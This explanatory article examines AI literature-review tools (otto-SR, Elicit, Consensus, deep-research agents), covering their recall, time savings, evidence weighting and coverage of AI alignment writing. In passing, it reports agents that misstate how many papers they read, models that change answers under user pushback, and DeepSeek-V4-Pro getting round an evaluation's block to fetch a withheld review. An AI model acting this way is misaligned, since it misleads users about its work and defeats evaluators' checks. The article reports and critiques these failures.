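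Before that, they compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. On 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies the original reviewers had included, while the researchers, following the usual two-person procedure, kept 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the rest. In data extraction, otto-SR got 93.1% of the facts right, while the researchers got 79.7% right.

The Cochrane test involved 146,276 records. According to the revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors found 64. Some of the additional 50 may be newer than the original reviews, because the team was updating those reviews as well as reproducing them. After two people checked the output, the pooled results became statistically significant in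 two reviews and lost their significance in another, so missing studies can change the conclusions doctors take from a review.

These results don't contradict Lau and Golder's, because otto-SR had an easier starting point. The original abstract describes a workflow "from initial search to analysis", but the revised one covers only screening, data extraction and an assessment of each study's risk of bias. On the project page by Cao and colleagues, the "literature search" step consists of uploading a file of citations, so somebody has to search the databases beforehand.

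| Test | What the tool started from | Share of relevant studies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and Golder, Elicit, whole process | A question | 39.5% |
| Lau and Golder, Elicit, screening alone | The top 500 papers from its own search | 67% |
| Elicit's own test, abstracts | Papers to screen | 97% |
| Cao and colleagues, otto-SR | Records that people had retrieved | 96.7% |

If otto-SR had screened the papers that Elicit retrieved for Lau and Golder, and had done as well as in its own test, the two tools together would have found only about 52% of the studies in the original reviews.

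Otto-SR's advantage over people should also be treated with caution. Elicit reports that pairs of human reviewers find 98% of relevant papers when screening abstracts, much higher than the 81.7% Cao and colleagues report for the whole of screening, so whether a tool is "superhuman" depends partly on which humans it is compared with. Outsiders have also had little chance to test otto-SR. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians at the University of British Columbia, describes the tool as still unreleased in 2026, and the page's compiler could not get access to assess it in July 2025.

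The problem extends beyond one tool. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, surveyed published evaluations and found that these evaluations rarely included safeguards that a reader could verify.

### How much time do they save?

Lau and Golder report that Elicit has claimed to speed up systematic reviews by up to 80% and save 16 hours per review. If both figures describe the same job, that job takes 20 hours without Elicit. A systematic review usually takes 6 to 18 months, so the 16 hours presumably refer to a much smaller piece of work. The 80% is the company's upper limit, not an average from a controlled comparison.

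Otto-SR's time of two days looks more dramatic, and Cao and colleagues equated it with about 12 work-years of traditional reviewing. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that this estimate assumes one work-year per review. A review can take a year without occupying one person full time, since drafts spend weeks waiting for comments. The revised Otto-SR abstract leaves out both figures.

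Pairs of people also had to check every disagreement between otto-SR and the original reviews. If otto-SR wrongly accepted records at the same rate as in the five-review test, about 3,100 irrelevant records would have passed screening. At a minute per record, checking those would take each person in a pair 51 hours. That is still far less than the more than 2,400 hours each would need to screen all 146,276 records at the same speed.

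But the tool saves time only if nobody reads the records it rejected. A team that trusts the rejections can finish in weeks, while a team that has to defend every exclusion to a regulator may still have to read much of what the tool rejected. Screening recall therefore has a large effect on how long a review takes. A tool that wrongly rejects 3% of relevant papers might be good enough to use without checking its rejections, but one that wrongly rejects a third is not.

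The time needed for data extraction depends on how easily someone can check each data point. Otto-SR's accuracy of 93.1% on 4,495 data points leaves about 310 errors, and finding them all means checking all 4,495. If the tool shows the source passage for each one and a check takes 30 seconds, this takes 37 hours. If the checker has to search the paper for five minutes each time, it takes 375 hours, and some reviewers might prefer to extract the data themselves. Bianchi and Vogt (2025) tested Elicit's extraction from randomised trials and concluded that people still needed to verify it, especially for complicated entries such as intervention effects.

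These calculations use invented checking speeds, so they can't replace timing real teams. A good test would randomly assign similar reviews to teams with and without a tool, hold both to the same standard and count all the hours, including those spent learning the software and correcting its errors. Harasgama and colleagues (2026) found a lack of studies that tested automation under ordinary working conditions or compared different AI approaches to the same stage of a review, and called this a significant research gap. There is good reason to expect large time savings in screening, but much less reason to estimate a percentage saving for the whole review.

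### Did the agent read the papers?

Any estimate of time saved also assumes that the tool did the work. In Stuhlmüller's story about 100 cancer-drug papers, the general agents reported that they had not done all of it. Byun added on The Cognitive Revolution that many models report having treated every document alike and are "just completely wrong about it". The story comes from one informal trial that Stuhlmüller and Byun, who compete with those agents, had run two days earlier.

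The agents' admissions are weak evidence. A model's answer to "how many papers did you actually analyse?" is generated text, like its report, and may change just because the question sounds sceptical. An agent that read 100 papers could produce an apology for skipping some, and one that read 30 could produce a claim of 100. The podcast's host says the founders consider language models too easily swayed to be relied on alone for decisions.

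The logs would show how many papers the agent opened, and Hirsch and colleagues have used such logs to trace citation errors. For a closed product, a tester could insert an invented code word deep in each of 100 papers and ask for a table of the code words. Each blank or wrong entry would indicate a passage that the agent didn't reach or didn't use. The test might take an afternoon and would work equally well on Elicit and its competitors.

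Sometimes the agent can't read a paper's full text. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a 2026 scoping review, used Elicit for a quick overview and planned conventional searches to extend it. In July 2026, Elicit ranked 5,000 records on young people's care and put forward 20 for full-text screening, but it couldn't access the full text of 10. One of the reviewers went through all 20 and retrieved six of the missing texts. None met all the criteria for direct evidence, so the gap did little harm this time, but someone had to get the papers to find that out.

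### What the review organisations allow

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence all set standards for systematic reviews, and they now have a joint position on AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows reviewers to use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. People must oversee the AI, and the reviewers remain responsible for everything in the review.

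Authors must disclose any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, for instance about whether a study qualifies or how strong the evidence is. Help with spelling and grammar generally needs no mention. For the rest, the statement asks them to report:

- the tool's name and version, and the date they used it
- what they used it for and which parts of the review it affected
- why its use was justified, with evidence that it performs well enough for this kind of review
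- any financial or other interest they have in the tool, and who funded it
- its limitations, and how these might have affected the review

The statement supports the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations, under which developers should also publish how their tools work and how well they perform. Neither document is binding on companies.

Flemyng and colleagues see AI as a possible improvement where reviewers already use less thorough methods. In rapid reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone and misses an estimated 13% of relevant studies. An AI second screener that caught 96.7% of the missed studies would reduce the loss to about 0.4%. The real figure would be higher, because vague abstracts are hard for both screeners to judge. But reviewers wouldn't need to trust the tool's rejections, since a paper goes forward if either screener accepts it.

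RAISE guidance from March 2026, which Cochrane reproduces in part, rates types of tool for each task, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". Intermediate ratings require human verification or a test within the review itself. Verification typically means someone reads the entire output, which limits how much time the tool can save. The guidance accepts Elicit, Undermind and Ai2's Asta for exploring a subject early on, but rules out such agents for formal evidence retrieval.

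One objection to AI-assisted reviews is that a systematic review's search must be reproducible, and Lau and Golder could not see the query that Elicit sent to its index. Human reviewers' searches often aren't reproducible either. *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* (2023) examined 453 database searches from 100 published reviews. Only 47 of the searches could be repeated to within 10% of the original number of results, and only one review gave enough detail to reproduce its search fully. Human reviewers can fix this by publishing their search terms, but Elicit's users can't because the query is hidden from them.

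Cochrane is also testing tools inside real reviews. It chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions and expected results in the latter part of 2026. Wellcome paid for part of the study, so charitable money already supports independent testing in medicine. But Cochrane selected tools for screening and data extraction, where it considered language models most promising, so the study is unlikely to show much about searching, the stage where Elicit lost the most studies.

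## Can the tools weigh evidence as well as collect it?

An assistant that has found every relevant study still has to decide what conclusion they support together. If six small studies suggest that a supplement improves memory and one large, careful trial suggests that it doesn't, a good reviewer will usually believe the large trial. An assistant that treats all seven as equals may tell its user that the supplement works, even if it cites every study accurately. Preventing this requires evidence weighting, which means giving studies more or less influence on a conclusion according to their design, size, quality and relevance.

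### How human reviewers do it

Reviewers usually begin with each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct distorted the result. For randomised trials, many use a Cochrane checklist called RoB 2. It covers how the trial assigned participants to groups, whether participants got the treatment as planned, how much data is missing, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Reviewers rate each of these five areas, and the trial as a whole, as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

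If the studies measured the same thing, reviewers can pool them in a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × effectᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ (standard error of study i)²

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a study's estimate. Quadrupling the number of participants roughly halves the standard error, which gives the study about four times the weight. The weight doesn't depend on quality, so a large, badly run study still gets a large weight. Reviewers therefore often repeat the calculation without the trials at high risk of bias to see whether the answer changes.

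Finally, they rate how certain the combined evidence is. The usual scale, GRADE, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and observational evidence starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies have serious flaws.
- **Inconsistency:** their results differ and nobody can explain why.
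- **Indirectness:** they tested different people, doses or outcomes from the ones in the question.
- **Imprecision:** there is too little data to rule out chance.
- **Publication bias:** studies with disappointing results probably exist but never appeared.

People have adapted the scale to other subjects. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of machine-learning research, started its comparisons between methods at low certainty because researchers had chosen the baselines in their own papers. All of the comparisons ended up at low or very low certainty.

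### Why counting papers misleads

Counting the papers for and against a claim, the simplest alternative to weighing the evidence, can give the wrong answer. Suppose a treatment works, and ten small trials test it, each with a 30% chance of reaching statistical significance. On average, three will reach it and seven will report "no significant effect", so the count will go against the treatment. The chance that six or more reach significance, giving the right answer a majority, is below 5%.

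Pooling the same ten trials would almost certainly detect the effect. A trial with a 30% chance of significance produces, on average, an estimate about 1.44 standard errors above zero, short of the 1.96 it needs. Combining ten equal trials divides the standard error by the square root of ten, so the pooled estimate averages

1.44 × √10 ≈ 4.5 standard errors above zero

and reaches significance more than 99% of the time. The seven "failures" were never evidence against the treatment. About nine in ten of these trials would show some benefit, just not enough to rule out chance. More research makes the vote worse, too. With 100 such trials, about 30 would succeed and a majority would be almost impossible.

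Pooling has a weakness too, because it can only use the trials that reviewers can find. If journals published only the three successes, the vote would be three to nil and the pooled estimate would overstate the true effect by about 80%. Reviewers therefore look for missing studies before they trust an average.

### The Consensus meter

Consensus, one of the specialist assistants, displays a count of this kind. If someone asks a yes/no question, it tags each paper "yes", "no", "mixed" or "possibly" and shows the balance on a meter. Clarkson University's July 2026 guide, *Consensus Tips 1*, still describes the meter this way.

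The meter doesn't appear to adjust for study quality. A guide from SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, uses the example of whether chess training improves children's academic performance. The meter showed 41% yes (7 studies), 12% possibly (2), 24% mixed (4) and 24% no (4). These percentages count each of the 17 studies equally. The meter would show the same result if the seven "yes" studies were uncontrolled classroom studies and the four "no" studies were large randomised trials.

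Consensus does show some information beside the meter about the quality of the papers behind each answer, including their average age, citation count and journal rank, and how many were randomised trials. In another of the library's examples, only three of the 16 papers marked "yes" were randomised trials. Quality may also affect which papers are counted, since Consensus ranks results by citation count, recency and journal impact, according to UBC Wiki. Careful users can therefore discount a majority that rests on weak studies, though anyone in a hurry will probably just remember the percentage.

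Giving randomised trials more weight in the count would help a little, but any ratio (such as one trial to five surveys) would be arbitrary, and seven small trials could still outweigh one good one. To fix this properly, the assistant would have to extract the size and standard error of each effect from the full papers.

### Can a model recognise a weak study?

Several teams have given language models the checklist that reviewers use. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 trials at random from 50 published meta-analyses. It compared the original reviewers' risk-of-bias ratings with those of a new three-person panel and those of OpenAI's o3, which received each full paper with detailed instructions. Kappa in this table measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect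 agreement.

| Who is compared | Same overall rating | Kappa | One "high", the other "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the new panel with each other | 70% | 0.56 | not given |
| Original reviewers and new panel | 54% | 0.36 | 3 of 50 |
| o3 and new panel | 46% | 0.23 | 4 of 50 |
| o3 and original reviewers | 36% | 0.14 | 7 of 50 |

The model did worse than people, but even two groups of human reviewers gave a trial the same overall rating barely more than half the time. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 other trials that human reviewers had rated with RoB 2. The models' agreement with those ratings (kappa) ranged from 0.06 to 0.13, and the researchers put the usual figure for trained human reviewers at only 0.15 to 0.20. On a further 100 trials rated with an older and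 simpler Cochrane checklist, the models reached 0.27 to 0.39. Cochrane's own ratings aren't a fixed standard either, since *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* found that they differed significantly from those of three experienced reviewers.

This is a good argument against dismissing the models. If careful people disagree this much, no model could agree closely with all of them, and some of the models' "errors" may be correct. In the test by Gandhi and colleagues, o3 rated 34% of trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the new panel and 12% for the original reviewers, who may have been too lenient.

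Human raters also disagree, but that doesn't make the models' ratings useful. The panel rated 11 trials as high risk, and o3 flagged only five of them, along with 12 others. When Nyrhi and colleagues had the same model rate the same trials twice, kappa between the two sets of RoB 2 ratings was only 0.34 to 0.52. The models also failed to retrieve trials' public protocols, even when they had correctly identified the registration numbers.

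All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* compared GPT-5's modes with human reviewers and found its agent mode stronger at critical appraisal. Performance still varied a lot by task.

### Harsh with a checklist, trusting without one

The models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested mostly found too many problems, but models tend to find too few when they have to draw a conclusion from studies. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 models the same studies that experts had used in 100 systematic reviews, so the models had to weigh the evidence but not search for it. Every model lacked the experts' scepticism about low-quality findings. Longer inputs generally made performance worse, and larger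 models weren't consistently better.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, found something similar with questions from Cochrane reviews. GPT-5 answered 67.8% of them correctly but rated the quality of the evidence correctly only 38.8% of the time. It got 75% right when the correct answer was "yes", but 37% when the correct answer was that there was no evidence either way. The main test gave the models no papers to read, so it partly measures memory. A language model wrote the questions and answers from the reviews' abstracts, and human checkers agreed with 85% of a sample.

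These are different tests of different models, so they can't prove that one model is both too harsh and too trusting. But both findings could be true of the same model if it can list a study's flaws when asked and then ignores them when it writes the conclusion. In that case, changing the workflow would fix much of the problem. An assistant could rate every study first, store the ratings, and be prevented from calling evidence strong if most of it has serious flaws. A company could build that without a better model, although the ratings would still be as unreliable as the ones in the table.

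Retracted papers should be the easiest part of the problem, because retractions are on record. Crossref, the organisation that registers most papers' DOIs, offers a large free database of them. An assistant can check each paper against this database and drop or label the retracted ones. An assistant that relies on the text alone may miss them, because a copy indexed before the retraction won't mention it. Removing a retracted paper also does not remove its influence on later work. If a fraudulent trial supplied a third of the patients in a meta-analysis, the meta-analysis may remain in the index with no warning.

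### Summaries that claim more than the study

A model can also lose information it needs to weigh evidence when it first summarizes a study. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in men over 65, and the model's summary reads "the drug lowers blood pressure". Anyone working from the summary can't tell that the evidence is indirect for a woman of 40.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied to a whole category of people or things without a number or a word like "some", used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Such conclusions appeared in 20% of the original medical abstracts and 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries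 of them.

Asking for accuracy made this worse. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the figure rose to 80%. Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts didn't differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries, but this comparison left out Claude.

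Their definition is strict, and they didn't assess whether the broader claims were true. "The drug lowers blood pressure" may be reasonable if 20 earlier trials found the same. Changing the tense is also a smaller fault than inventing a recommendation. Still, a summary of one study should report what that study found.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on current models. The closest evidence is *Generics in science communication* (2026), which reports that ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping phrasings for scientific results, while human respondents clearly disliked them. That suggests the tendency outlasted the models of early 2025, but a stated preference doesn't show how often summaries are faulty. One easy remedy for tool makers is to set a model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) to zero, which cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7.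 Adding a second model as a checker may help less. *Sci2Pol* (2025) found that leading models often passed overstated claims as fully supported because they missed the limits stated in the source.

### Leading questions and first impressions

A reviewer's conclusion shouldn't depend on what the person asking hopes to hear. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit told The Cognitive Revolution that models are still "easy to push around". In his example, a user asks how likely a clinical trial is to fail, and the model answers 30%. The user then asks whether it has considered how often trials fail on average, and the model apologises and raises its estimate. If the user points out that there is little research on the molecule, the model changes its estimate again. An expert would usually reply that they had already considered these things.

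Stuhlmüller said that models are improving at this and that he couldn't predict what would sway them. This is one person's experience, and he sells a product meant to fix the problem. But literature-review assistants are especially vulnerable because the wording of a question also affects the search. Embedding search finds passages that resemble the question, so "why does screen time harm teenagers?" may well retrieve more papers about harm than "does screen time affect teenagers?" The model could then weigh those papers perfectly and still reach a slanted answer. Users can test for this by asking the question in both directions and comparing the sources.

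The order of the evidence also matters. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 200 questions from medical reviews, with about 16 candidate studies per question and four rounds of searching. The researchers scored each study from −1 to +1 by which side it favoured. Putting the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24, although the full set was identical. Real search engines don't sort papers by their conclusions, so this is closer to a worst case than to normal use.

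Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction that predicts the scores of the studies the agent didn't read and adjusts for how likely the agent was to choose each one it did. This reduced the effect of order from 0.24 to 0.15, and it worked better on a publicly available research agent. But the correction estimates the average of all candidate studies with equal weight, which is a more refined version of counting papers. They note that the method could use quality weights instead, but somebody would have to supply them.

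A single bad document can mislead an agent. *DRNOISE* (2026) kept the question, the accurate records and the search tool the same and added one plausible document that directly stated a wrong answer. Agents often accepted that answer without working through the records that contradicted it. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites another test, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence they found early or repeatedly. Repetition is a poor guide in science because ten papers may all repeat the same original study.

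### Elicit's answer

Stuhlmüller attributes the instability to the lack of a coherent picture behind a model's answers, and Elicit is trying to build that picture outside the model. He said that when he used Elicit to research a friend's cancer, about 5,000 papers remained after filtering, and he doubted that a model could reason well about all of them at once. Elicit instead wants the model to read papers one by one and update an explicit representation of what they imply, which he tentatively calls a "world model".

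The representation of a drug's mechanism might be a diagram of causes, with an arrow for each step, such as an antibody binding to its target and the cell then releasing a substance. For a business plan, it might be a spreadsheet. The representation should let the system work out what will happen, what would happen if a doctor intervened, and what would have happened if the doctor had done something else. These answers should be consistent with each other. Because the representation is separate from the model, a person could inspect it and find the arrow they disagree with.

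The design fairly directly limits how easily a user can sway the answer, since asking "have you considered...?" would change it only if it changed something in the diagram. The design does less to account for the quality of individual studies, since a language model still decides whether a weak paper justifies an arrow. Elicit lets users set their own quality rules, such as excluding case studies or requiring at least 1,000 participants. Byun conceded that the agent still has only a "fuzzy understanding" of which sources are better. Elicit is working on a confidence level for each claim.

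Stuhlmüller called the world models an ongoing research project and said he didn't want to claim that Elicit had solved the problem. A fair independent test would give the system the same papers in different orders, with users who state opposite opinions, and measure how much its conclusions change. It would also have to check whether the conclusions were right, because a system that never changed its conclusions would pass the first part.

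### Why nobody notices

Poor weighting is harder to detect than a broken citation, which a reader can find by clicking on it. In the invented example of ten trials, an assistant could write "three trials found a significant benefit and seven did not, so the evidence does not support the treatment". Both counts have accurate citations, and software that compares sentences with their sources would approve the sentence. The mistake is drawing that conclusion from the counts. To catch it, a reader would need to know about pooling and have the effect sizes, and a reader with both would have little need for the assistant.

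The only general way to check a tool's conclusion is to compare it with one that experts reached by a sound method. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, did this with questions from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews. They split each conclusion into single facts and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's facts that the review supports with the share of the experts' conclusions that the agent covers. They also blocked access to the reviews so that agents had to work from other evidence. They had to fix the block after DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a memorised identifier to fetch a review from a medical database.

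The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 out of 1. Consumer tools, including OpenEvidence and Google's AI Overview, scored between 0.361 and 0.522, even though they were allowed to find the actual review.

These scores understate how well the agents did. A true statement counts against the agent if the Cochrane review doesn't mention it, and the filter removed any web page containing the word "Cochrane", which presumably hid some legitimate studies. Two experts who labelled the agents' facts agreed only 69% of the time. The score also doesn't separate failures to find evidence from failures to weigh it. But these problems don't easily explain the consumer tools' poor results, since an expert answer to each question was already on the web.

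Better reporting would help users judge for themselves. Spitale and Germani propose in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (2026) that literature tools report how much their summaries leave out and whether the reader can recover it. Logs could also help by showing whether an agent opened a paper's methods section. Stuhlmüller pointed out that an agent that never opened that section can't have used it to judge the study's quality.

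Companies have less reason to improve how their tools weigh evidence than to fix citations. Good weighting is even harder to prove to customers, because the tools must be tested against expert judgements, which are expensive to collect and often conflict. Medicine has more to test against than most fields, with thousands of existing Cochrane reviews.

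## How well do the tools cover a small field such as AI alignment?

AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, has no equivalent of Cochrane's library to test a tool against. It is also harder to search than medicine because so much of it appears outside journals. Researchers might publish new results as arXiv papers, AI company blog posts or institute reports. They might also post them on LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and AI, or on the Alignment Forum, its smaller sister site for alignment researchers.

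*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to map this literature. Its two largest individual sources were the Alignment Forum and arXiv. Software sorted the articles from both into five clusters by the meaning of their titles and abstracts, and the team named the clusters after skimming them. One cluster, "alignment foundations", covered work aimed at settling the field's basic concepts. This cluster contained most of the field's seminal work, and most of its articles were on the Alignment Forum. A tool that searched only papers in 2022 would therefore have missed much of what those papers were building on.

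Nobody seems to have published a current figure for the share of alignment research outside journals and conferences. Any such figure would depend heavily on what counts as research. LessWrong, for example, had 45,933 posts by May 2026, according to the dataset *lesswrong 260509*. But the posts cover many subjects besides AI, 2,095 of them announce events, and half are 577 words or shorter.

Even specialists can miss a large part of the literature. The first version of Kirchner and colleagues' corpus showed the number of alignment papers on arXiv declining in recent years, which surprised them. They then trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section. When they included the papers it found, the corpus showed rapid growth instead.

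### What the paper indexes leave out

Elicit builds its index from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed. The index includes arXiv preprints, and Elicit can use their full text because they are free. The index excludes books, dissertations and "non-academic publications", which rules out forum posts and presumably most company blogs.

Trying a second assistant may not turn up forum posts that the first one missed. Trinity College's *AI-Based Library Research Tools*, a library guide from October 2025, says that Elicit and Research Rabbit both draw on Semantic Scholar's collection, which comes from partnerships with academic publishers. Consensus also searches an index of scholarly papers, so it probably misses similar material. Users can check any of these tools in a minute by entering the exact title of a well-known forum post.

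The indexes do contain references to the missing work, because academic papers cite it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, cites a LessWrong post and an OpenAI blog post. An assistant that follows citations could find such a reference but be unable to open the post.

Elicit has partly closed the gap. Its *Research Agent* searches the open web "for grey literature and content not indexed elsewhere", according to the agent's web page, where grey literature means research published outside journals and conferences. Most of the specialised sources it advertises, such as gene databases, drug approvals and abstracts from cancer conferences, are for drug companies. The agent has no dedicated source for alignment posts, so it finds them only if a general web search turns them up.

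### Finding a post is easier than judging it

General deep-research agents have always searched the open web, and the forums don't try to block them. LessWrong publishes a version of its pages for AI agents that gives them access to its search, posts, comments and topic tags.

The tools can still fail to access sources. *jbkjr's Shortform* reports that Claude failed to fetch LessWrong pages at least 75% of the time because of rate limits, and a reply mentions the same problem with arXiv papers. The 75% is one user's undated estimate, and the problem may have been fixed since. But an agent that can't open a post may still describe it from a search snippet or from memory, and the user may not notice.

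An agent that has opened the post must decide how much to trust it, without most of the signals it would have for a medical trial. Forum posts aren't peer reviewed, and few academic indexes count their citations. Citation counts can also mislead for important papers. Anthropic publishes much of its research on the inner workings of language models on a website called Transformer Circuits. In a comment on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former member of the team behind the site said that the arXiv copies of its papers have almost no citations, presumably because people cite the web versions. A tool that favours highly cited papers, as OpenScholar does, could easily drop them.

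Forums have their own signal, karma, a score based on readers' votes. It's useful, but it measures what readers liked, so a clear post on a popular subject will probably score higher than a difficult proof. *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for a peer-reviewed journal, calls the feedback on informally published work "extremely uneven and illegible". Only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert review.

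The planned journal would pay reviewers and publish their names. According to an earlier announcement of *An Alignment Journal*, the reviewers would also write a "synthesis abstract" for each paper. An assistant could use those abstracts as evidence of quality, but they would cover only papers submitted to the journal, not the thousands of older posts.

### Tools built for the field

People in the field have built their own collections and search tools. The oldest large collection is the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which grew out of the corpus of papers and forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues assembled. It adds newsletters, course readings, video transcripts, and the blogs of AI companies and individual researchers.

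Individuals have since built several search engines and announced them on LessWrong, in *Semantic search over every LessWrong post*, *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong*, *Show LW* and *Aaron Bergman's Shortform*. The main human-written survey is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, now in its third year. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for it.

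| Collection or tool | What it holds | Who runs it | How current it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Dataset | 14,271 documents of many kinds | Volunteers at AISafety.info | Public copy out of date |
| Search over every LessWrong post | All LessWrong posts | One person | Checks for new posts every few hours |
| Search engine for LessWrong and Substack | About 372,000 posts and comments | One person | Nothing after 19 April when announced |
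| Alignment Scry (*Show LW*) | LessWrong, arXiv, Hacker News and other sites | One person | Adds thousands of items a day |
| Bergman's search engine | Effective-altruist and rationalist writing | Bergman | About a month behind when announced |
| Claude's database of papers | Close to 4,000 papers since 2020 | One person | Accepts suggestions |
| Shallow review | About 800 links | Arb Research | Covers the year to November 2025 |

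The public copy of the Alignment Research Dataset has fallen out of date. In August 2024, the latest upload on StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* page was nine months old. In 2026, one of the people working on the dataset described themselves as "the main bottleneck" to updating it and said the code didn't yet collect comments. AISafety.info's chatbot answers questions from the dataset, but its developers set up a separate process to fetch new articles, so its answers may not be out of date even though the public copy is.

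Building a search engine, on the other hand, has become very cheap. Alignment Scry took its developer a couple of weeks to build with AI coding tools from late 2025. It lets an AI agent write its own database queries, such as a search for posts with over 200 karma that resemble a given essay. Searching every LessWrong post costs the developer $0.00000026 per query.

Several people have also built almost the same tool. When the developer of that search engine pasted its own announcement into it, the top result was the announcement of the earlier LessWrong search engine. The earlier engine's developer thinks the LessWrong team could easily add such a search itself, and expects that part of the project to become obsolete.

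These search engines find documents similar to a question or a draft. They don't write a review or check which of two conflicting posts is right, so the user or another AI agent has to do both.

### Could an agent simply read all of it?

The best reason to think the gap will close by itself is that the literature is small and mostly public. An agent that can read everything doesn't need a good index. In 2026, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a former quantitative trader new to the field, came quite close to this.

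Claude first collected about 350 papers from its own searches and existing lists. The trader then gathered every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety papers, and wrote a summary and tags for each. The entries were meant to be short enough for an AI working on a particular problem to go through them all and decide which papers to read properly. At 150 words each, 4,000 entries would total 600,000 words, which some current models can take in at once.

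The forums are larger, but an agent could read them too. The mean lengths in *lesswrong 260509* imply

45,933 posts × 1,324 words ≈ 61 million words

906,338 comments × 106 words ≈ 96 million words

Reading all 157 million words would cost about $470 at an illustrative price of $3 per million. Most of that text isn't about alignment, so a well-designed agent would skip much of it. But to read everything, even a model that could take in 750,000 words at once would need more than 200 batches, and would then have to combine its notes from each batch.

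Even if Claude had read every paper it received perfectly, the project would still have missed work that its search didn't find. Forum posts rarely have formal reference lists, so a citation-based search seldom finds them, and the trader acknowledges that they are underrepresented. Commenters quickly noticed other omissions, including two papers from Transformer Circuits and everything from Distill, an online machine-learning journal. The database also has limited coverage of 2020 and 2021 and is biased towards work connected to the first 350 papers.

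The trader also did not measure how accurate the summaries were. Unlike PaperQA2's summaries, they were written before anyone had asked a question, so they may omit details that a later question depends on. Claude also rated papers for novelty and applicability, but the trader advises against giving those ratings much weight.

The trader, a newcomer to the field, believes that most of the 4,000 papers aren't substantive and that academics write many of them to advance their careers. If this is even partly right, someone who wants to understand alignment needs help choosing a small number of papers more than they need access to additional ones.

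The optimistic argument is therefore mostly right about access and cost. Large AI developers and hobbyists are making this literature easier to search, and a missing blog is simple to add once somebody notices it. Selecting and weighing the material is harder, and some work is inaccessible to an agent however well it reads. The Shallow review uses only public information, so it omits private Google documents and Discord conversations, and it says it is therefore off by an "unknown factor".

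### Reviewing arguments

Alignment researchers rarely produce results that can be pooled the way a medical reviewer pools trials that measured the same outcome. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes it as tied together by "a shared goal, as opposed to a shared methodology". Two researchers might study the same danger, one by running an experiment on a language model and the other by proving a theorem, and their results can't be meaningfully averaged.

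Experiments can also be hard to combine because researchers define the same word differently. The Shallow review lists 11 pieces of work on detecting lies and deception by AI systems. In some, a statement counts as deceptive only if the model intends to deceive, while in others the model only has to believe the statement is false. If one detector caught 95% of lies under the first definition and another caught 80% under the second, nobody could tell from those figures which detector was better. An assistant that put both figures in the same column of a table would mislead its user, even though each figure was accurate.

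Sometimes the reviewer wants to study the definitions themselves. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analyses 94 alignment papers to find out what their writers take human values to be. The papers may never state many of these assumptions outright, and data extraction works much better for details that are usually written down, such as sample size.

To review a debate, a reviewer needs to track each claim, what its terms meant, who objected and whether the reply answered the objection. Suppose a researcher posts an argument that AI systems trained to be helpful will resist being switched off. A commenter points out that this holds only if the system has goals beyond its current task. The researcher agrees and defends a narrower claim in a post a year later. An assistant that cites only the first post would describe its argument accurately but miss that the researcher has abandoned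 it. A citation checker wouldn't flag the omission, and a corpus without comments wouldn't contain the objection.

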